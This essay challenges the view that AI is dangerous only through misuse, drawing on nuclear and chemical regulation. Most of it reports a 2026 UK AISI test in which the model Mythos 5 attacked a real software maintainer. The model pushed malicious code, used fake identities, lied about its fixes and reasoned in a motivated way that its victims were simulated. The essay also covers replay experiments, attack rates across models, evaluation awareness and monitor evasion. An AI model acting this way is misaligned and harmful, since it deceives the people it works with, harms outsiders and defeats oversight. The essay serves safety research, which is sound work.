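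Deliberate attacks have killed more people in total than accidents. Poison gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, by the usual estimate, and Iraq's attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 killed up to 5,000 people in a day. But an accident at a badly run pesticide factory in Bhopal killed about as many people as the Halabja attack.

If the Chemical Weapons Convention had existed in 1984, the tank at Bhopal would not have counted as a weapon, because making pesticide is a permitted purpose. India responded with an environmental protection act in 1986, amendments to the Factories Act in 1987, and rules on planning for chemical accidents in 1996, according to *Establishing the National Institute for Research in Environmental Health, India*. Governments thus use a weapons treaty to deal with people's intentions, and safety law to regulate tanks, valves and training even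 when people mean well.

Like "chemicals", "AI" covers a whole technology with mostly peaceful uses. The misuse argument compares it to chemical weapons, which are defined by their harmful purpose. If AI were compared to the chemical industry as a whole, its dangers would include both misuse and accidents like the 1984 Bhopal gas leak.

### Kilograms and purposes

Some critics say AI is too vague to regulate. Eden makes the milder claim that the difficulty of defining AI "undermine[s] our ability to assess its risks". Nuclear and chemical law suggest two ways around this problem, since each sets its limits without a general theory of what makes the technology dangerous.

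The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to bombs, uses a measure called the significant quantity. IAEA (2022) defines it as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, stresses that the figure allows for losses during manufacture and is not a critical mass, the amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

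The significant quantity is as clear a physical threshold as arms control has, but it is still disputed. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier charge that the agency's figures for bomb-usable materials are "not technically valid or defensible". The threshold is also hard to apply in a large plant. A plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from used fuel handles 1,000 significant quantities. A measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent would leave 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, that inspectors could not account for by weighing alone.

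| | Nuclear material | Toxic chemicals | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the international rule looks at | Type and mass of material | Purpose, checked against type and quantity | No worldwide rule yet |
| Example | 8 kg of plutonium | Chlorine, lawful for treating water and unlawful for gassing people | None |
| Main difficulty | Measuring precisely in large plants | Proving what someone intended | Models are easy to copy and have many uses |

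No worldwide treaty defines dangerous AI by quantity or by use, though the EU's AI Act does some of both by setting computing thresholds and listing high-risk uses. A quantity rule for AI would probably count chips or calculations, and like the EU's thresholds it would go out of date, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was when the IAEA began work in 1957.

The chemical treaty is the better answer to the complaint about vagueness. "Chemical" is at least as broad a word as "AI", and even "toxic chemical" covers much of what a hardware shop sells. The negotiators kept the definition broad so that it would include poisons nobody had invented yet, and they used purpose to distinguish legitimate uses from prohibited ones. Legislators could similarly ban the use of any AI system to attack a hospital's computers without first settling what AI is.

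The principle of consistency would carry over too. If a customer says it uses a model to write advertisements but sends thousands of requests about breaking into hospital networks, an investigator can see from the records that its behaviour doesn't fit its stated purpose.

But proving a purpose can take a long time. The finding on Kafr Zeita came more than nine years after the attack. A rule based on purpose also works only if somebody has the forbidden purpose. It wouldn't cover an AI agent that does harm nobody directed, just as it wouldn't have covered the tank at Bhopal. Safety rules would have to cover such cases, and they don't need an exact definition of AI either, since a factory inspector can require a working refrigerator without a theory of chemistry. So the vagueness of "AI" is a weak objection to regulating it, though it is a fair objection to a law that only requires "AI" to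 be safe.

### Whether AI is the same sort of technology

The misuse argument also needs AI to resemble the weapons. Researchers have compared them at length, mostly to find lessons for governments. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for this purpose. They cover the early control of new technologies, strategy between rival states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The usual similarities are that both technologies have peaceful and military uses, matter greatly to powerful states and could do harm on a global scale. Among the usual differences are that software is harder to detect than uranium, that private companies lead the work on AI, and that there is no agreement about the risks like the one that followed Hiroshima. (Historians at the Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen consider even that story too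 simple.)

Hatz argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons can be useful even where the comparison fails. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. An AI treaty that locks in one country's lead could meet the same objection, even if chips have little in common with uranium.

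That is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but useful lessons aren't enough to support the misuse argument. Anyone who infers that AI's danger has the same source as the bomb's has to show that the two are alike in whatever makes the bomb dangerous.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe three differences between AI and nuclear technology in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is weapons. AI has no ingredient like plutonium that a few countries can keep from the rest. And even one old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position in the world, whereas AI becomes gradually more valuable as it improves. They conclude that AI is "not a weapon at all", and want existing bodies, such as medicines and aviation regulators, to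 deal with its particular uses. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) had already rejected the IAEA as a model.

Their second reason is the most disputed. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) counts physical ingredients among the few important similarities, since developers need advanced chips to train a large model just as bomb-makers need enriched uranium or plutonium. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reply that smugglers have moved advanced chips into China on a large scale and that better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Both sides seem partly right. Controlling chips can slow down a country or company that wants to train the largest models, but it does little once someone has released a trained model, because anyone can copy it. Hatz notes that nuclear material has no direct equivalent of this copying.

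The main difference Klyman and Piliero themselves identify between nuclear technology and AI is more damaging to the comparison. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel, so inspectors can treat those steps as warning signs. Peaceful and harmful AI can't be separated this way, because the system that writes a company's mass emails can also write disinformation. In 2022 researchers reported that software for discovering medicines could also be used to find toxic molecules. In this respect AI is much more like chlorine, which is used both to disinfect water and as a weapon, than like plutonium.

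The same AI system can serve both well-meaning and malicious users, which is a reason to worry about misuse. But comparing AI to weapons or industrial chemicals undermines the argument that misuse is the whole danger. The Goldsboro bomber crash, the nuclear false alarm of 1983 and the Bhopal gas leak show that both can be dangerous without anyone intending harm. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) instead groups AGI with radio and the internet, as an information technology that has military effects only when someone connects it to hardware. That requirement offers some protection, but a great deal of hardware is already connected, and Dumbacher mentions successful cyberattacks on an American pipeline and a water treatment plant.

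CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* treats nuclear winter, the global cooling and failed harvests that could follow a nuclear war, as the better comparison for AI. It focuses on slow damage to whole systems, such as the erosion of trust in what people read. The comparison fits the case against the misuse thesis well, because the failed harvests would be an unintended result of the war.

### Singer's three mechanisms

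Singer's argument is more careful than his title, which suggests that humans are the danger and machines are not. He discusses a King's College London study in which language models playing national leaders in simulated crises turned to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. He thinks such studies worry people about the wrong thing, because no leader would hand over the most important decision of their life. A 2024 American law calls for a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that year that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

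The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* describes it as apparently designed to fire the remaining missiles if sensors detected nuclear strikes and contact with the general staff was lost. By other accounts, a crew in a bunker still had to give the final order. Either way, Soviet leaders were willing to automate much of the decision to launch, though only for a war in which they might already have been killed.

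Singer then names three ways AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war. AI feeds an arms race, because governments fear that whoever falls behind will never catch up. It causes miscalculation through deepfakes, errors and overconfidence in new weapons. It also guides missiles that manoeuvre around radar, which can cut the time leaders have to judge a warning from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

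None of the three requires anyone to misuse AI. A government that builds a better missile for deterrence and an analyst who trusts a faulty summary are using the technology as its makers intended. Most of the scholars Hatz reviewed would not call the competition over AI an arms race, since AI isn't a particular weapon, but the competition can still leave both sides worse off. Hatz also describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase the risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner.

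So Singer's essay supports only the claim that people will make the final decision, which is much weaker than the misuse thesis. Keating doubts that this is much comfort, and asked what it means to have a human in the loop if "the human is getting all their ...". Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* reports that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI tools into their nuclear command systems to process more information faster. Petrov could check the satellite data against separate ground radar. An officer who sees both through one AI system's summary has lost that check, even though a person still decides.

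The comparison with weapons has a further limit, which applies to accidents as much as misuse. The dangers from the bombs at Goldsboro and the tank at Bhopal were physical, and engineers could reduce them by adding a switch or repairing a refrigerator. Unlike a chlorine tank with a locked valve, an AI agent chooses its steps towards a goal, so when a safeguard blocks one route it may try another, whether or not anyone wants it to.

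## An AI agent that attacked a real software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran an exercise in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to break into a simulated computer network. When it failed, the model tried to get in through a real software project whose developer had nothing to do with the exercise. Nobody at AISI asked the model to attack the developer, or wanted it to. The attempt is hard to explain if the danger of AI comes only from people who choose to use it harmfully.

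### The test and the attack

AISI was measuring how well AI agents can hack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the task as a capture-the-flag challenge, where the player must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's staff gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. They also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity, to find out the most the models could do. UK AISI's *Incident Report* calls both choices common practice and stresses that the public cannot use the models this way. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited security organisations without the filters built into Fable 5, its public counterpart.

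AISI's staff also made mistakes. In some runs, their instructions barred the agent from a part of the network that the intended solution used, so the agent had reason to think no permitted method would work. They hadn't told the agents not to deceive people either, because they hadn't thought it necessary for models that developers had trained to behave well.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first. When these failed, it wrongly concluded that a public project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offered a way into the test network. It submitted a change containing malicious code to the project. The project's maintainer decides which changes to accept, so the agent created several fake identities to press the maintainer for approval. It also tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants into running harmful code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos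 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer pointed out problems, the agent called them an "honest mistake", pretended to fix them and tried to put the malicious code back. The maintainer never accepted the change. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within about an hour. It found no evidence that the agents had harmed anyone. A review of all 122 runs of the challenge, across seven models, found 19 actions outside the permitted scope.

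| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The faulty instructions only partly explain this behavior. UK AISI found that the agent behaved the same way even in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

### Replaying the attack

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", meaning characters invented by the test's designers. If it believed this, the attack might have been a mistake about where the exercise ended. AISI's researchers tested that explanation by replaying the run (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

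On a long task, an agent's software periodically replaces the full record with a summary, which the agent then works from. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change and replaced words such as "persona" that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then made up to 16 further edits. Some removed details that the model had treated as signs of a simulation. Others added statements that the maintainer was outside the exercise, that the model was on the live internet, and that the attack would affect real people. During the replays, a simulator generated realistic replies to the agent's commands, so the agent could not reach the internet. The researchers tested nine levels of editing, from none of the 16 edits to all of them, and ran 25 replays of up to 50 turns at each level.

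With all 16 edits in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, counting both preparing and attempting a harmful action as continuing. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which told the agent to leave the maintainer alone and undo what it had already done. It still continued in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent, but the order clearly worked much better than the facts had. If an agent stops when someone forbids an attack but not when it learns that the victim is real, it is safe only if someone has foreseen the attack.

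The edited summary still listed the attack among the agent's next steps, so Mythos 5 was working from contradictory notes. A person might also follow a to-do list without thinking hard about the warnings around it. Järviniemi and colleagues add that users would normally set limits in their own instructions, and an agent might take those limits more seriously than a line in a summary.

The researchers also questioned the model separately, giving it the same summaries. After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With more edits it gave those answers more often, yet it attacked just as often when it went back to work, so an honest mistake about the maintainer can't explain the attacks. Five other models (Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also frequently attacked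 in situations where they answered that doing so would cause real harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

When Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated, it often argued badly, and the researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument. The most common, found in 90 per cent of the answers they examined, cited a file in the project written for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. In about a third of the answers, the model reasoned that the exercise had to be solvable, so this route must be part of it. This is circular. In 12 per cent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were fake, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

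All of these bad arguments supported continuing the attack. Less capable Claude models used them less often, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its attack went on. Yet in 18 of 25 replays, Opus 5, which the researchers used as a judge, found that the new evidence suggested the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish its task. They had no access to the details of its training, so this explanation is a guess. They also relied heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove its choices.

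### How newer models behaved

To find out whether the July attack was a fluke, the researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges that could lead an agent to attack someone outside the exercise. They ran each challenge several times with eight models and counted how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
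| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attacked, but their reasons differed. According to its written reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have attacked if doing so had been easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because it reached its text limit in about three-quarters of its runs.

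The newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they suspected far more often that someone was testing them for misalignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. A model that behaves well because it thinks it is being tested may not behave well in real use. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI says it cannot rule out that the models behaved better because they recognised the test.

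Anthropic's audits give a rough idea of how much test awareness would be needed to explain the change. Investigators look inside a model for signs that it is treating a situation as a test and acting on that belief. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found such signs in 32 per cent of transcripts for Opus 5, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for the later Mythos 5.2. If Opus 5.5 had treated AISI's challenges as tests at the same rate, and had attacked as often as Mythos 5 in the remaining runs, it would have attacked in about 38 per cent of all runs (0.64 × 60). It attacked in none of 300. Either it recognised nearly all of AISI's challenges as tests, which is possible because hacking exercises may look more like tests than Anthropic's audits do, or its behaviour really had improved.

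GPT-6 Astra instead wrote, in 89 per cent of runs, that the replies to its commands were fabricated, which was true. Its 32 per cent rate may therefore be higher than it would be on the real internet. But in July Mythos 5 had also described its targets as simulated when they were real, so AISI advises testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model described the situation as having no real consequences.

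### Whose failure it was

People set up everything that made the July attack possible. They chose a hacking task, connected the agents to the internet, removed the filters, wrote some of the instructions badly, and had no system for monitoring the runs in real time. On this reading, the agent was a tool that its operators used without proper safeguards. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in those conditions attacked real targets. The case for this reading is even stronger for four earlier incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had given them access.

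On the other reading, Mythos 5 was an agent and the attack was its choice. AISI's staff asked it to break into a simulated network. Without being asked, it came up with the idea of using false identities and targeting the maintainer. It continued even after a stranger exposed the malicious code, and it defended its conduct with arguments it had invented.

Comparing runs is more useful here than arguing over the words "tool" and "agent". Seven models faced the same kind of challenge with the same open internet, and Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs while five others never did in 44, so the choice of model mattered. The operators' choices mattered too. An explicit prohibition cut the attacks in the replays from 25 out of 25 to 3, and an agent without internet access could not have reached GitHub. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both a failure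 of operational security and the model's motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

AISI and Anthropic can be fully responsible for what Mythos 5 did, even though its behaviour was part of the danger. Similarly, if a dog's owner leaves the gate open and the dog bites the postman, the owner is to blame, but the postman still has good reason to care which dogs are likely to bite.

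AISI's staff accepted a risk and, by their own account, misjudged it, but they did not choose to harm anyone. Accepting a risk is not misuse, as with the bombs that fell on North Carolina. The incident caused no known harm, but it is still evidence about danger, which is what the misuse thesis concerns.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who compared the word "AI" to "vehicle", developed the tool reading most fully in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. A normal technology, in their sense, can be as important as electricity or the internet, which changed society gradually while people stayed in control of them. They expect the same of AI, and they think the harm a system can do depends more on how much power people give it than on how clever it is.

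They therefore rely mainly on safeguards outside the model. A company can give each system only the access its job requires, monitor what it does, and install automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other hazardous machinery. They argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests is less reliable, because harm depends on context that the model often lacks. For example, the same email might be an advertisement or the start of a fraud. They also expect organisations to trust a system with important tasks only after it has done minor ones well.

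Much of what happened in July fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Ordinary precautions stopped the attack. A maintainer read the code before accepting it, a member of the public opened it in an isolated environment, and AISI's general security monitoring picked up the traffic. In response, AISI tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, and they would surely agree.

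But they do not hold the misuse thesis, because they treat accidents as a separate risk from misuse. They give the companies that build and deploy AI the main responsibility for preventing accidents. So even on the best version of the tool reading, AI can be dangerous when nobody means any harm.

Critics doubt that people will be as careful as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the writer Scott Alexander argued that people were already adopting AI much faster than the essay predicted, including for serious professional work. The July incident supports this objection better than any example Alexander had. AISI exists to find dangers in AI models, yet its staff left internet access on because the risk had seemed acceptable with earlier models. They admit that they "did not revisit that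 judgment quickly enough". Narayanan and Kapoor want organisations to rely on a good record on earlier tasks, but here such a record misled some of the most cautious users of AI.

An agent's explanations of its actions can make monitoring less reliable. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed one of the earlier incidents, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

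Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that AISI detected the attack, stopped it and changed its methods, and that aviation became safe in much the same way. They would be right about this test. Cutting off internet access is a surer remedy than better training because it works however the model behaves. But an agent that a company uses to answer email or maintain a website is useless without access. People also need to know what such an agent will do with its access, which takes research like AISI's into the model's behaviour.

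### Whether any of this needs the concept of AGI

Neither reading depends on whether Mythos 5 is AGI. Describing what the system can do explains more than the label. It can work on a computer for long periods without supervision, write malicious code, open accounts, compose persuasive messages under false names, and look for another route when one fails. This breadth matters, because a narrow program that only searched for software flaws could not have researched the maintainer or apologised for an "honest mistake". But it consists of a few abilities that testers can check one at a time.

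A score for closeness to AGI would not have predicted the attacks either. Among OpenAI's models, the share of runs with an attempted delivery rose with capability, from 0 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for Astra, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that this could continue. Among Anthropic's models, the share fell after Mythos 5. Astra attacked about half as often as Mythos 5, even though Astra prompted September's declarations that AGI had arrived and Mythos 5 had prompted none.
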